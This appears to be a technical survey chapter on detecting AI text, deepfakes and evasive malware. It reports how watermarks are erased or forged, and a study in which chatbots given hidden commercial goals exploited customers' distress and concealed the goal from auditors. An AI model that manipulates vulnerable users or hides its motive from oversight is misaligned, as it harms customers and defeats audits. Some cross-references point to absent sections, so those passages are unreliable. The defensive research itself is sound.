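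In the most widely studied scheme, the key divides all possible tokens into a "green" list and a "red" list before each step, and the model becomes slightly more likely to choose a green token. People who don't know the lists use green tokens only as often as chance predicts. With E for the number of green tokens in a text of T tokens, and p₀ for the share expected in human writing, the detector computes

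z = (E − p₀T) / √(T × p₀ × (1 − p₀))

The detector flags the text if z passes a threshold. For example, if half of all tokens are green by chance and a 200-token text contains 130 green ones, z is 30 / √50 ≈ 4.2. Human text would score that high less than once in 50,000 times if its tokens were independent. The provider can choose a very low false-alarm rate, which is hard to do with a naturally occurring trace.

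Paraphrasing weakens the pattern. If it replaces half the tokens with words that are green only by chance, the expected number of green tokens falls from 130 to 65 + 50 = 115, and z drops to 2.1. About 2% of human texts would score at least that high. z falls further if each green list depends on the preceding tokens, because changing one word also changes the lists for the words after it.

Using the same green list throughout avoids that extra loss but makes forgery easier. An attacker can collect watermarked text, learn which tokens are unusually common, and write a text that the detector attributes to the model. Carmona and colleagues compared how well watermarks resist an attacker who knows the published design and chooses whether to erase the watermark or forge it. Google's SynthID watermark derives its lists from the preceding tokens. Forging it succeeded only 6% of the time, but paraphrasing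 erased 66% of the signal. The watermarks that survived paraphrasing better could usually be forged.

Their own design, KeyedLex, chooses a list according to the grammar of the previous sentence, which paraphrasing changes less than it changes the words. Its detector tries every list, so it can find the pattern even if the grammar has changed, but KeyedLex still lost about half its signal. In *Vaporizer* (2026), neural paraphrasing removed every watermark tested, but always damaged the text's meaning, readability or grammar.

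An attacker can misuse a watermark without learning the lists. Kodama, Diwan and colleagues (2025) point out in *SimKey* that harmful text added to a genuine watermarked passage can inherit the mark, making the provider appear responsible for it. A missing watermark also proves little, because the text may have come from a model that doesn't add one.

### A heartbeat in the skin

Blood absorbs more light than the surrounding tissue, so facial skin changes colour slightly with every heartbeat. Software can recover the pulse from an ordinary video by averaging the skin's colour in each frame and looking for a regular rhythm, usually between 0.7 and 4 beats per second. Researchers call this remote photoplethysmography. A generated face has no blood flow, so several teams built detectors on the assumption that a fake video would have no valid pulse.

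In 2025, Clemens Seibold and colleagues at the Fraunhofer HHI research institute in Berlin showed that this assumption can fail. They filmed twelve people in a studio, recorded the heartbeats of some of them with medical sensors, and used two methods to put other faces on them in the videos. The fakes still contained the pulse of the person originally filmed. On average, the heart rate extracted from the fakes differed from that person's measured rate by 1.9 beats per minute with one method and 3.2 with the other, compared with 1.8 for the unaltered videos. The institute announced that the heart-rate patterns matched exactly (Fraunhofer HHI, 2025), which overstates the result, because the correlation over time was strong for one method but only moderate for the other.

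A face swap changes the person's identity but follows the source video frame by frame, so the faint colour changes that a pulse causes in the skin can carry over with the expressions and head movements. A detected pulse therefore shows that a camera filmed a living person at some point, but not that the face belongs to that person. A pulse had seemed to appear only in genuine videos because early tests used older, lower-quality fakes. Better face-swapping software preserved the pulse as a by-product, without anyone trying to evade the detector.

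In tests by Harraq and Aldwairi (2026, *PulseGuard*), an earlier heartbeat detector's AUROC fell from 0.999 on old face swaps to 0.576 on fakes that animate a single photograph to match recorded speech. Heartbeat detection should in theory work best on these fakes, because they have no source video to supply a pulse.

A simpler method appeared to solve the problem. In *Pulse or Provenance?* (2026), also by Harraq and Aldwairi, a classifier using basic colour changes in the face reached an AUROC of 0.998 on talking-face fakes, while one using software designed to extract a pulse reached only 0.869. That order is suspicious, because a better measurement of the pulse should have given better detection. Further tests showed that the classifier was using something else:

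- Colour changes in the background worked as well as those in the face, with an AUROC of 0.998.
- Adding an artificial pulse to the fakes' colour readings hardly helped them pass as real. The share that did so rose from 2.0% to 2.5%.
- Smoothing out rapid changes in the readings, well above the usual heart rate, made 97% of the fakes pass.

The classifier had learned to recognize rapid colour flicker between frames. Harraq and Aldwairi suggest that generators introduce it when they render each frame from the same photograph, because nothing ties the small colour errors in one frame to those in the next. Flicker is also an effect of C, but it can disappear if generators improve or someone processes the video. (The smoothing test changed the detector's input numbers, not the videos themselves.)

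The classifier's results also depended on where a video came from. When trained on one collection, it flagged 99% of the genuine videos in another as fake. Its high score on videos like those it was trained on therefore didn't show that the theory about heartbeats was right or that the classifier could recognize fakes in general.

Seibold's team proposes examining how blood flow varies across the face instead of looking for a single pulse. A first detector of this kind had an AUROC of 0.874, but the team expects attackers may learn to imitate these patterns too. Fraunhofer HHI also suggests cryptographic markers that verify a video's authenticity. Like watermarks, these would be effects added on purpose.

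### An assistant's hidden goal

Companies that put an AI assistant on their websites write it a system prompt, a set of instructions that customers never see. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when this prompt contains a commercial goal. In one of their examples, an airline customer who is very short of money asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. Without a goal, the assistant recommended the refund all 20 times. When the airline instructed it in the prompt to promote the voucher, the assistant gave the customer's lack of money as a reason to take it.

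The researchers wrote 540 such scenarios, each with two options. They recorded which option a model recommended without a goal, and then made the other option the operator's goal. Each customer message mentioned a vulnerability, such as anxiety or lack of money, or stated the opposite. Two AI judges labelled the 619,600 replies from 15 models, and human annotators checked a sample.

When the prompt included a goal, 14 of the 15 models pushed it, and 12 used distress or money worries to do so. The exception, GPT-6.1-sol, steered the customer towards the goal option in at most 2.1% of replies. Among the nine open models, the share of replies that did this rose from 13.9% without a goal to 54.1% with one.

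The team then defined three detection tasks for an auditor who sees the conversation but not the prompt:

- **T1, screening.** Does the reply push an option by exploiting something the customer disclosed?
- **T2, exploitation.** Given that the reply pushes an option, does it exploit the disclosure, or does it argue from the merits?
- **T3, attribution.** Given that the reply pushes an option, did the operator set a goal, or did the model push it without one?

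For T2, the better of two fine-tuned classifiers was right 79% of the time when it had only the reply and 83% when it also had the customer's message. The message matters because a reply that is harmless in one conversation can be exploitative in another. In a separate test, the researchers reversed the customer's disclosure and kept the reply the same. Where this changed the correct label, a classifier with only the reply could do no better than guess, but one with both texts was 96.1% accurate.

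An auditor would start with task T1. In a sample where 9.1% of replies were exploitative pushes, the best classifier caught about two thirds of the pushes, and about two thirds of its alarms were correct.

In T3, the hidden cause C is the operator's goal. The classifiers did well until the operator told the assistant to hide that goal. The table gives the AUROC of classifiers that had only the replies. In the "overt" prompt, the operator stated the goal without asking the assistant to hide it. In the other three, the operator asked the assistant to hide the goal by writing like a neutral adviser ("covert"), writing like a caring friend, or giving only plain facts.

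| Training replies | Tested on overt | Tested on covert | Tested on caring friend | Tested on plain facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overt | 93.8% | 59.2% | 88.3% | 48.0% |
| Covert | 57.9% | 95.3% | 94.2% | 92.8% |
| Caring friend | 72.9% | 80.5% | 99.5% | 59.3% |
| Plain facts | 45.9% | 79.8% | 53.2% | 99.6% |
| All except the tested style | 63.9% | 81.7% | 94.7% | 79.8% |

A classifier trained on overt replies could still recognize most pushes worded like a caring friend, with an AUROC of 88.3%, but it scored 48.0% on pushes worded as plain facts, no better than guessing. Training on covert replies raised the AUROC on them to 95.5% for one type of classifier (the 95.3% in the table averages two types). The last row of the table gives results for strategies left out of training. Its 79.8% on plain facts is a better guide to what an auditor could expect from an unfamiliar way of hiding a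 goal. Two human annotators also found covert replies difficult, judging 56% and 66% of a set of 50 correctly.

### Can a true statement reveal a motive?

A classifier trained on plain-facts replies reached 99.6% on them, so their wording must differ consistently from that of replies written without an operator's goal. The first classifier reached 48.0% because the differences it had learned did not carry over to plain-facts replies.

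However, those differences don't necessarily reveal a motive. The assistants with a hidden goal had also been told to use a calm, factual tone, while the assistants without a goal had not, so a classifier could succeed by recognizing the tone. The results in the table support this explanation. The classifier trained on plain facts scored only 45.9% on overt replies, which served the same goals in a different style. A fairer test, which Jiang and colleagues don't report, would include assistants told to give plain facts but given no goal.

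A single true sentence may contain no information about the assistant's motive. If an honest assistant and one with a hidden goal are equally likely to tell a customer that a voucher never expires, the likelihood ratio is 1, and no amount of training will enable a detector to tell the two apart by that statement alone. The motive can affect which facts the assistant includes or omits and which option it favours, but an honest assistant may sometimes make the same choices.

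These choices become more informative over many conversations. Under the plain-facts prompt, the open models pushed the goal option in 21.4% of replies, compared with 13.9% without a goal. One push therefore has a likelihood ratio of only 21.4 / 13.9 ≈ 1.5. But suppose an auditor collects 300 independent conversations, and the assistant pushes the option in 64 of them, which is about 21%. The combined likelihood ratio is

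(0.214 / 0.139)⁶⁴ × (0.786 / 0.861)²³⁶ ≈ 450

This is strong evidence of a goal, even if no single reply is suspicious. The calculation requires the auditor to know how often the same model would push that option without a goal, which an outsider may not be able to measure. An operator could also weaken the evidence by having the assistant push the option less often, but would then influence fewer customers.

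Monitors that read a model's internal activity instead of its replies can also be evaded. Jiang and colleagues suggest that platforms hosting these assistants could require operators to register their commercial goals. An auditor could then look up a declared goal instead of inferring it from the conversation, though an operator might not declare one.

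## Retraining on evasive samples and protecting features malware needs

When malware evades a detector, the defender can label the evasive version as malware, add it to the training data and retrain. But the attacker can then look for a way past the retrained detector. In iterative retraining, the defender repeatedly searches for evasive versions and retrains on them before deploying the detector.

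Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, set out a version that works with any learning algorithm and any attack:

1. Train the detector on labelled examples.
2. Attack the detector, starting from each malicious example.
3. Add every new evasive version to the training data, labelled as malicious.
4. Retrain, and repeat until the attack produces nothing new or the number of rounds reaches a limit.

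In their experiments, the attack usually ran out of new evasions after 5 to 20 rounds.

The procedure approximates the solution to a game in which the defender moves first. The defender chooses a detector h, and the attacker responds with O(h), the best evasions of that detector. The defender anticipates this response and looks for

max over h of u(h, O(h))

where u measures how well the detector does after the attack. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game. O can be a feature-space attack or a program that rewrites real files.

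If the loop stops because the attack finds nothing new, every evasion that the attack can produce against the final detector is already in the training data. Therefore

errors on the original training data after the attack ≤ errors on the enlarged training data

For example, if the final detector misclassifies eight examples in the enlarged data, the attack can get at most eight of the original malicious files past it. This bound applies only to the training files and the attack the defender used, and a real attacker may search better. The bound also fails if the defender stops early or removes some of the added examples to restore the original balance between malicious and benign files.

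### Hardening four PDF detectors

A feature-space attack takes much less computation than an attack on real files, so defenders would like to use it for retraining. In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) tested whether this works for malicious PDF files.

A PDF consists of linked objects, such as pages and scripts. Two of the four detectors in the study, SL2013 and Hidost, use the file's structure by recording which paths through the links are present. SL2013 has 6,087 of these yes-or-no features and Hidost has 961. The other two detectors are versions of PDFRate, which uses 135 features of a file's content and metadata, such as its size and how often certain keywords occur. PDFRate-R uses the values of these features, while PDFRate-B uses only whether each value is zero.

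The real attack was EvadeML, which inserts, deletes and swaps objects in a malicious PDF. It produces 48 variants at a time, keeps the most promising ones and changes them again, for up to 20 generations. It has access to the detector's score but not its internals. A sandbox, an isolated system for running suspicious files, checks that each variant still behaves maliciously.

The feature-space attack changes the features E directly into a new set E′ that minimizes

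f(E′) + λ × ‖E′ − E‖²

Here f is the suspicion score and λ sets how heavily each change is penalized. The formula does not require that any working PDF have the features E′.

Tong and colleagues hardened each detector with each attack separately, then ran EvadeML on 100 malicious files held out of training. The table shows the share of these files that failed to evade the detector. In the last column, the feature-space attack could not change certain features, as explained below.

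| Detector | Original | Hardened with EvadeML | Hardened in feature space | The same, with some features fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16% | 96% | 62% | 87% |
| Hidost | 2% | 98% | 70% | 100% |
| PDFRate-R | 2% | 96% | 100% | not applicable |
| PDFRate-B | 100% | no retraining needed | 100% | 100% |

Hardening with EvadeML barely affected accuracy on ordinary files. After feature-space hardening, the AUROC stayed at about 99% or higher, but Hidost and PDFRate-R caught noticeably less malware at false-alarm rates below about 1%, where an operator would want to set the threshold.

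Feature-space hardening worked fully for the content-based detectors but not for the structure-based ones. Tong and colleagues conclude that the type of feature matters, though their experiments don't isolate the reason. One likely reason is that the simulated attacker can erase any structural path, including those a malicious script needs to run. The detector then trains on examples that no working malware could match. PDFRate-B's resistance to EvadeML probably comes from its yes-or-no features, since adding copies of a keyword the file already contains doesn't change them.

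In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) compared three other tasks to look for an explanation. On Windows malware, a detector correctly classified 76.3% of files modified by a real attack before hardening and 76.8% after feature-space hardening. Using four times as many simulated examples made no difference, but retraining on the real attack raised the figure to 95.2%. On traffic from botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, feature-space hardening raised the detection rate under a more realistic attack to 100% on all three datasets, from as low as zero.

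The researchers measured whether the simulated and realistic attacks moved examples in the same direction, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The average was 0.88 to 0.97 for botnets but only 0.39 for Windows malware. A similar direction may be necessary for hardening with simulated attacks to protect against realistic ones, but it isn't sufficient. On two text-classification tasks the figures were 0.89 and 0.92, yet hardening with unrealistic misspellings gave much less protection than hardening with realistic synonym substitutions. The botnet result is also a weaker test, because the "realistic" attack changed features within known constraints and didn't produce actual traffic.

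Simulated attacks are tempting because they are much faster to produce. In the malware experiment, producing a simulated evasive file took 0.002 seconds, compared with 45 seconds for a real one.

### Finding the features that malware needs

Tong and colleagues improved the simulated attack by forbidding changes to conserved features, which an attacker can't change individually without breaking the malicious function. For example, a PDF that attacks through a script needs an object that contains the script.

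To find these features, the team's software deletes one object at a time from a malicious PDF, along with the path that leads to it, and runs the result in the sandbox. If the file still behaves maliciously, it didn't need that path. If the malicious behaviour stops, the software tries replacing the object with one from a benign file instead of deleting it. A path counts as conserved for that PDF only if both deletion and replacement stop the malicious behaviour.

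Different malicious files need different paths, so the researchers combined the results into a single list. They dropped a path if the files that didn't need it outnumbered those that did by at least three to one. This left eight conserved features for SL2013, seven for Hidost and four for PDFRate-B. Half of SL2013's eight involve JavaScript, and the others include the path to the document's pages. The method works only for yes-or-no features, so it doesn't apply to PDFRate-R.

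Statistical feature selection misses many of these features because it selects those that differ between malicious and benign files in the training data. Nearly every PDF has pages, so their presence has a likelihood ratio close to 1, but removing them can break a malicious script. Other features separate the two groups well only because attackers are careless. For example, whether a PDF names its author may be useful evidence, but an attacker can easily add a name. When the researchers tuned a standard selection method to keep eight of SL2013's features, only three of them were conserved features. The method had to keep 510 features to include all eight conserved ones.

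Conserved features alone make a poor detector. A version of SL2013 that used only these eight features withstood every EvadeML attempt, but it missed 11% of ordinary malware even at a false-alarm rate of 4%, which is too high when malware is rare.

The researchers therefore kept all the features in the detector and used the conserved ones to restrict the simulated attacker, who now had to minimize

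f(E′) + λ × ‖E′ − E‖², subject to E′ᵢ = Eᵢ for every conserved feature i

The evasive examples added to the training data keep the paths that malware needs, so the detector can still learn to use those paths as evidence. With this change, feature-space hardening stopped EvadeML on 87% of the test files for SL2013, up from 62%, and on all of them for Hidost, up from 70%. The change also reduced the loss of accuracy at low false-alarm rates.

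The choice of conserved features can matter a lot. When the researchers fixed only the features involving JavaScript, which an expert would probably pick, SL2013 improved further, to 100%, but Hidost fell to 53%.

### Attacks missing from the retraining

The detectors hardened with EvadeML did best against EvadeML, but several of them failed against attacks they hadn't seen. Tong and colleagues tested them on five others:

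- **MalGAN** uses a neural network to add innocent-looking features. It evaded most of the detectors hardened with EvadeML every time, but never evaded those hardened with conserved features fixed. (The researchers changed only feature vectors in this test and did not build the PDFs.)
- **Mimicry and Mimicry+** make a malicious PDF resemble benign ones. The stronger version, Mimicry+, usually evaded the PDFRate-R detector hardened with EvadeML, while the versions of PDFRate hardened in feature space remained robust.
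- **Reverse Mimicry** puts a malicious script into a benign PDF. It defeated most of the detectors hardened with EvadeML. It also got some files past the structure-based detectors that used only conserved features, because it placed the script on paths that those detectors don't record.
- **A custom attack** exploited a flaw in how PDFRate's software reads keywords. It always evaded a detector that used only conserved features, and evaded the PDFRate-R detector hardened with EvadeML 70% of the time. PDFRate-B, hardened in feature space with its conserved features fixed, still caught 98% of the files.

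The last result shows that fixing the conserved features during training doesn't make a detector depend on them alone. The detector had learned enough from the other features to catch files whose conserved features the attack had hidden.

Retraining with EvadeML, which makes a wide range of edits, did not protect the detectors from attacks that used fewer kinds of edit. EvadeML searches for any evasion that works, so retraining on its results may protect only against the kinds of evasion it found. Some of the advantage of feature-space hardening may also come from having more examples. To save time, the researchers used only 40 malicious files for retraining with EvadeML, whereas the general procedure attacks every malicious file in the training data.

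Feature-space hardening doesn't always protect against unseen attacks either. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) studied a detector that converts Windows programs into images. It tested two attacks: PGD, a white-box method that slightly changes every pixel, and MalGuise, which rewrites parts of the program while preserving its function. Without hardening, PGD succeeded every time and MalGuise succeeded 13% of the time. Hardening against PGD reduced PGD's success rate to as low as 3% but gave no consistent protection against MalGuise. Hardening against MalGuise reduced MalGuise's success rate to between 3% and 5%, but PGD still succeeded every time.

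The remaining weakness to PGD may matter less in practice, because PGD is a feature-space attack. The lack of protection against MalGuise is more serious, because MalGuise produces real files.

A stronger version of the same attack can also defeat a hardened detector. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, the best detector hardened against small pixel changes missed 70% of the malware on average when the changes could be four times as large. A detector hardened against the larger changes missed 9%.

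Hardening can also slow training and make a detector miss more unmodified malware. The detector needed retraining each month to keep up with changes in malware, and each round normally took about 15 minutes. Adding MalGuise versions of both the older and the newer malware increased this to more than 18 hours and reduced the detection rate on unmodified malware by 32 to 44 percentage points. With MalGuise versions of only the newer malware, retraining took about 45 minutes, the detection rate fell by at most four points, and the protection was almost the same.

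### Learning how to attack

If hardening works best against the attacks used in training, the defender needs an attack that tries a wide range of realistic edits. In *How to Train your Antivirus*, Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) trained an attack using reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and reward. Its target was the part of a commercial antivirus system that analyses reports of what a program does when it runs, and it could make only changes that a working program could produce. After several rounds of retraining the detector, the attack's success rate fell from about 100% to about zero. The researchers warn that training on unrealistic attacks can weaken a detector against realistic ones, so the defender should include every feasible kind of edit and perhaps nothing else.

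*REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to disguise Android malware. Its attack adds pieces of code from benign apps, as the earlier attack by Pierazzi and colleagues did. The earlier attack starts afresh with every malicious app, but REPLICANT learns a policy, a general rule for choosing the next piece of code and deciding when to test the result. It can then apply that policy to apps and detectors it never trained on. Across 1,764 combinations of practice detector and target, REPLICANT evaded detection 78.8% of the time within 20 queries, using only the target's verdicts. The earlier attack succeeded 65.2% of the time.

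The team then used both attacks to harden the detectors. In each of 15 rounds, they trained a new white-box version of REPLICANT against the current detector and added all the evasive examples it found during training to the detector's training data. The table shows each attack's success rate after hardening, averaged over seven detectors.

| Attack used for hardening | Success of REPLICANT | Success of the earlier attack |
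|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 9.9% | 16.3% |
| The earlier attack | 62.4% | 35.6% |

Hardening with REPLICANT gave better average protection even against the earlier attack. McFadden and colleagues attribute this to more varied training samples. The earlier attack always picks the piece of code that looks best at each step, so it keeps using a small part of the available code. REPLICANT's policy tries many different combinations while it is still learning, and the detector trains on all those that work.

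The earlier attack still succeeded 51% of the time against one of the detectors hardened with REPLICANT, which is worse than the average result. Hardening also lowered the detectors' average F1 score on unmodified apps in the first month of testing from 80.4% to 74.8%, and one detector's score fell from 78.7% to 60.8%. Over three years, however, the hardened detectors did slightly better on average than the originals, perhaps because the extra variants helped them recognize newer malware.

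### New capabilities

Tests that reuse the attacks from training can make hardening look more effective than it is. *Phantomware* (2026) points out this problem in the evaluation of EXE-scanner, an earlier detector trained only on evasive files.

McFadden and colleagues measured how much difference it makes. They hardened the detectors using only half of the available pieces of code. REPLICANT succeeded 8.7% of the time when it was limited to the same half, but 91.3% of the time when it could use all of them. The attack method and the type of edit were the same, and only the selection of code had grown. This drop is much larger than the one for most of the held-out strategies in the GPU experiments. It shows the main limit of retraining, which is that it covers the attacks someone thought to include. (REPLICANT only adds code, so a monotone detector would block it by design.)

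Hardened detectors also become easier to evade when a defender updates them without further hardening. In another test, McFadden and colleagues labelled 400 new apps a month and used them to update the hardened detectors. The average success rate of a white-box attack rose from 0.1% to 19.4%. When they also ran a round of hardening on the newly collected malware each month, the rate was 0.6%, with almost no loss of accuracy on unmodified apps. But the attacker in this test used a fixed policy learned before the updates began. An attacker who trained a new policy against each updated detector would probably succeed more often.

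### Inferring the attacker from the attacks

Instead of guessing which attacks to include, a defender can try to learn about the attacker from the attacks that have already happened. Choi, Ma and Alfeld (2026), in *SHERLOC*, describe an attacker by three things: what the attacker believes about the detector (K), which changes the attacker can make (L), and what the attacker wants to achieve (G). Together these determine the attacker's best change, a*, to any input E. Given a set of observed changes aᵢ to inputs Eᵢ, SHERLOC looks for the attacker who would have made the most similar ones:

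minimize over K, L and G: Σᵢ ‖aᵢ − a*(Eᵢ; K, L, G)‖

The answer is usually not unique. Choi and colleagues prove that, for linear models, one can fix any two of the three characteristics at any values and still find a value of the third that makes the observed attack optimal.

Suppose a phisher changes a page's links but never its security certificate. The phisher may believe that the detector ignores certificates, or may be unable to get one. Both explanations fit the same attacks. Giving more weight to certificates would stop a phisher who can't get one, but a phisher who thought the detector ignored them could get one after learning of the change.

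An inferred attacker can still be useful if it behaves like the real one. Choi and colleagues used it to train a more robust model, through a penalty for vulnerability to that attacker instead of retraining on evasive examples. They measured the benefit as

gain = (D_inferred − D_baseline) / (D_true − D_baseline)

where D is how well the model withstands the real attacker. The three versions of D are for a defence based on the inferred attacker, on assumptions made before seeing any attacks, and on full knowledge of the real attacker. When SHERLOC had to infer the attacker's beliefs, the gain was between 0.89 and 1.00, so the defence got about 90–100% of the benefit of knowing the true attacker. On one dataset of handwritten digits, it got at least 95% of the benefit even though its estimate of those beliefs was hardly better than the initial assumption. When it had to infer the attacker's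 goal, the gain ranged from 0.72 to 1.05.

The benefit was often small. In the classification tests, even full knowledge of the attacker raised the probability assigned to the correct answer by only 2 to 6.5 percentage points. The experiments used simple models on data about building energy, breast cancer and handwritten digits, not malware. SHERLOC was also given the general form of the attacker's decision rule and had to estimate only its parameters.

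Malware defenders would also find SHERLOC hard to use, because it needs both the altered input and the original. They have neither when malware evades detection, so they would mostly be studying attacks that failed or were discovered later.

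## Detectors whose score cannot fall when evidence is added

A monotone detector's suspicion score never falls when an attacker adds features, so it blocks attacks that only add content. Unlike a hardened detector, it needs no examples of evasion to do this. Removing content may still lower the score.

### Why adding harmless content works

According to *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026), the tactic of adding harmless content goes back more than twenty years to spam filters, which people could evade by adding words typical of legitimate email.

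It works because most detectors add up the evidence. Suppose a program has two malicious features that score +3 and +2, and the attacker adds ten benign features that score −0.6 each. The total falls from 5 to

3 + 2 + 10 × (−0.6) = −1

If the alarm threshold is 2, the program now escapes detection. A detector that used the highest individual score instead of the total would still give the program a score of 3.

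Negative scores make sense when nobody tampers with the features, because a feature that is more common in benign programs is evidence that a program is benign. But an attacker can add such features without making the program any less malicious.

Ordinary neural networks have the same weakness. When the inputs record which features are present, each unit in the first layer adds up the weights of those features, so benign features can cancel malicious ones before the result reaches later layers. Herzog and colleagues measured this in DeepDrebin, a neural network that detects Android malware. During a white-box attack, the share of active units associated with malware fell from 28% to 13%, while the share associated with benign apps rose from 18% to 29%. After the attack, all 109 malicious apps that the network had previously detected evaded it.

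Using only the highest score prevents weak pieces of evidence from adding up. A program with one feature that scores +3 gets the same result as a program with twenty such features. Another solution is to keep the sum but forbid negative scores, which leaves the total in the example at 5. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) applies this to neural networks by requiring their weights to be zero or higher.

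### The guarantee and its conditions

Let E and E′ be two lists of feature values, and write E ≤ E′ if no value in E′ is lower than the corresponding value in E. A detector with suspicion score f is monotone if

E ≤ E′ implies f(E) ≤ f(E′)

The proof that this stops additive attacks is short. Let z be a malicious file that the detector flags, F the software that extracts its features and τ the alarm threshold, so f(F(z)) ≥ τ. If an edit T only adds features, then F(z) ≤ F(T(z)), and therefore

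f(F(T(z))) ≥ f(F(z)) ≥ τ

The edited file still triggers the alarm, however many additions the attacker makes and even if they know everything about the detector. The same is true if the edits also change features incidentally, provided those changes only raise feature values.

The proof requires both a monotone score and features that the attacker can only raise, but attackers can lower many common features. For example, some detectors use the proportion of each character in a file's readable text, and an attacker can lower one character's proportion by adding text made of other characters.

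Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, showed how much this matters. They trained neural networks on EMBER, a standard set of more than 2,000 features of Windows programs that includes such proportions. They then ran eight attacks on 200 malicious files that each network had caught. An ordinary network still caught 82.0% of its files under all eight attacks, while a monotone network caught only 71.5%.

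Designers can sometimes rewrite a feature so that attackers can only raise it. Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, did this in several ways:

- **Signatures.** Attackers can remove a trusted company's digital signature but can't easily add one. The feature therefore records that the signature is missing.
- **Counts.** Instead of the number of files a program opens, yes-or-no features record whether it opens at least 2, 4, 8 and so on.
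- **Packers.** Attackers can easily switch between packers, which are tools that hide a program's contents. A single feature records whether the program uses any packer at all.
- **Imports.** A program can load a library when it starts or later, while it runs. One feature covers both, so switching between them changes nothing.

The researchers dropped features that attackers can change freely, such as the internet addresses a program contacts. They judged that attackers would struggle to remove the remaining features, based on studying each type rather than trying to remove them.

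*Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applies the same idea to the execution logs of a running program. New log lines can never lower the probability that the detector assigns to the program being malicious, so it can raise an alarm early and later harmless activity will not reverse it.

### Are all robust detectors monotone?

Gimenez and colleagues call a detector robust if no edit available to the attacker can change its verdict from malicious to benign. They also prove a converse, that every robust detector is equivalent to a monotone one with redefined features.

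A detector can be robust without being monotone in its original features. For example, it can safely lower its score for files with Microsoft's signature if attackers can't obtain that signature. The detector becomes monotone if the feature is redefined to record that the signature is missing.

The converse follows almost directly from the definition. If no available edit can turn an alarm off, then the verdict, written as 0 or 1, is a feature that attackers can't lower. (The published proof assumes that edits never lower the score, which is more than the definition requires, but it also works if the verdict replaces the score.) Designers who are free to redefine the features therefore lose nothing by considering only monotone detectors, though the result doesn't tell them which features to use.

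ERDALT, a framework in the same paper, tries to learn suitable features from examples of attacks. Suppose an attacker can replace the Windows function CreateFile with an equivalent, CreateFileEx. Each replacement lowers the count of the first by 1 and raises the count of the second by 1. The sum of the two counts stays the same, so a monotone detector can safely use it.

ERDALT looks for such combinations automatically. Its first layer, L, computes weighted sums of the original features, and the later layers are monotone. If δ is the change that one edit makes to the features, training pushes the first layer towards L(δ) ≥ 0 for every δ in the examples. After n such edits,

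L(E + δ₁ + … + δₙ) = L(E) + L(δ₁) + … + L(δₙ) ≥ L(E)

so the score can't fall. This guarantee requires a finite set of possible changes, all of them known during training. Real attacks often violate this condition, because the same edit can change the features of different files in different ways. Gimenez and colleagues therefore describe ERDALT as only empirically robust.

The researchers gave ERDALT 1,033 evasive examples and compared it with other detectors that used the EMBER features. The last column shows the share of malicious files that were detected under every one of the eight attacks.

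| Detector | AUROC | Files still detected |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Monotone neural network | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| ERDALT | 93.0% | 96.0% |
| ERDALT, also trained on evasive examples | 85.5% | 100% |
| Random forest with selected features | 95.2% | 100% |

The random forest used only features whose values had never fallen in the example attacks. This simpler method beat ERDALT on both measures, although a random forest isn't monotone and offers no guarantee. All the attacks came from one software package, so these results may not hold for other kinds of edit.

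### The cost of ignoring benign evidence

A monotone detector can't lower a program's score because the program has benign features. Suppose a backup program has every feature of a piece of ransomware, such as reading and rewriting thousands of files, as well as a help menu and a settings page. The backup program must score at least as high as the ransomware, so the detector can't flag the ransomware without also flagging the backup program. The absence of suspicious features can still lower the score.

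Incer and colleagues compared a monotone detector with an ordinary one on 1.1 million Windows programs. They trained the detectors on data from before each of five dates and tested them on programs scanned just afterwards. The ordinary detector, using all the features, caught 74.6% of the malware with a false-alarm rate of 0.9%. The monotone detector, using a restricted set of features, caught 61.9% with a rate of 1.0%. The researchers call this drop of about 13 percentage points the "cost of security".

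Some of that drop may come from discarding features. Gimenez and colleagues isolated the effect of the monotone constraint by training detectors with and without it on the same 40 hand-picked features. The constraint lowered the AUROC from 92.3% to 76.2% for one type of decision-tree model, and from 89.9% to 69.0% for a neural network. Both monotone models withstood every attack, but the unconstrained tree model withstood the attacks on 99% of files. When the features are already hard to manipulate, the constraint may therefore add little protection while greatly reducing accuracy.

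A defender can recover some of the lost accuracy by running a monotone detector alongside an ordinary one and raising an alarm if either does. Incer and colleagues detected 73% of malware with one such combination, at a false-alarm rate of about 1.1%. The monotone detector caught 56% on its own, and no attack limited to additions can hide those files. Only the ordinary detector caught the other 17%, which could still evade it. Using a monotone detector alone would catch about 62% of malware despite such attacks, slightly more than the 56%, but it would catch less than the combination when nobody tries to evade.

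Microsoft combines monotone and ordinary models in its Defender antivirus software. It introduced its first monotone models in late 2018 and reported that they detect less malware overall but catch some that the ordinary models miss. On an average of 200,000 devices a month, one of them blocked malware that no other model caught.

Some attackers have impersonated real businesses to obtain trusted certificates for signing their malware, so Microsoft's monotone models ignore certificates. Incer and colleagues instead trusted only well-known signers that had signed at least 100 benign programs and no malware in the training data, which reduced the risk because a new certificate in another company's name would not help an attacker. A key stolen from a trusted signer would still help an attacker evade their detector.

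### MalSets

Herzog and colleagues designed MalSets, a monotone detector for Android malware, to reduce this cost. It uses the same kind of features as DREBIN, such as permissions and web addresses, each written as a short string of text. MalSets processes them in four steps:

1. A general text model from OpenAI converts each string into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers that represents the text.
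2. A small neural network converts each embedding into 200 numbers. It processes every string separately, so adding one string doesn't change the numbers for the others.
3. Maximum pooling keeps the highest value in each of the 200 positions across all the app's strings.
4. The final stage computes a weighted sum of these 200 values, with no negative weights.

Let hⱼ(s) be the number in position j for string s. The pooled value for an app with features E is

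rⱼ(E) = max over s in E of hⱼ(s)

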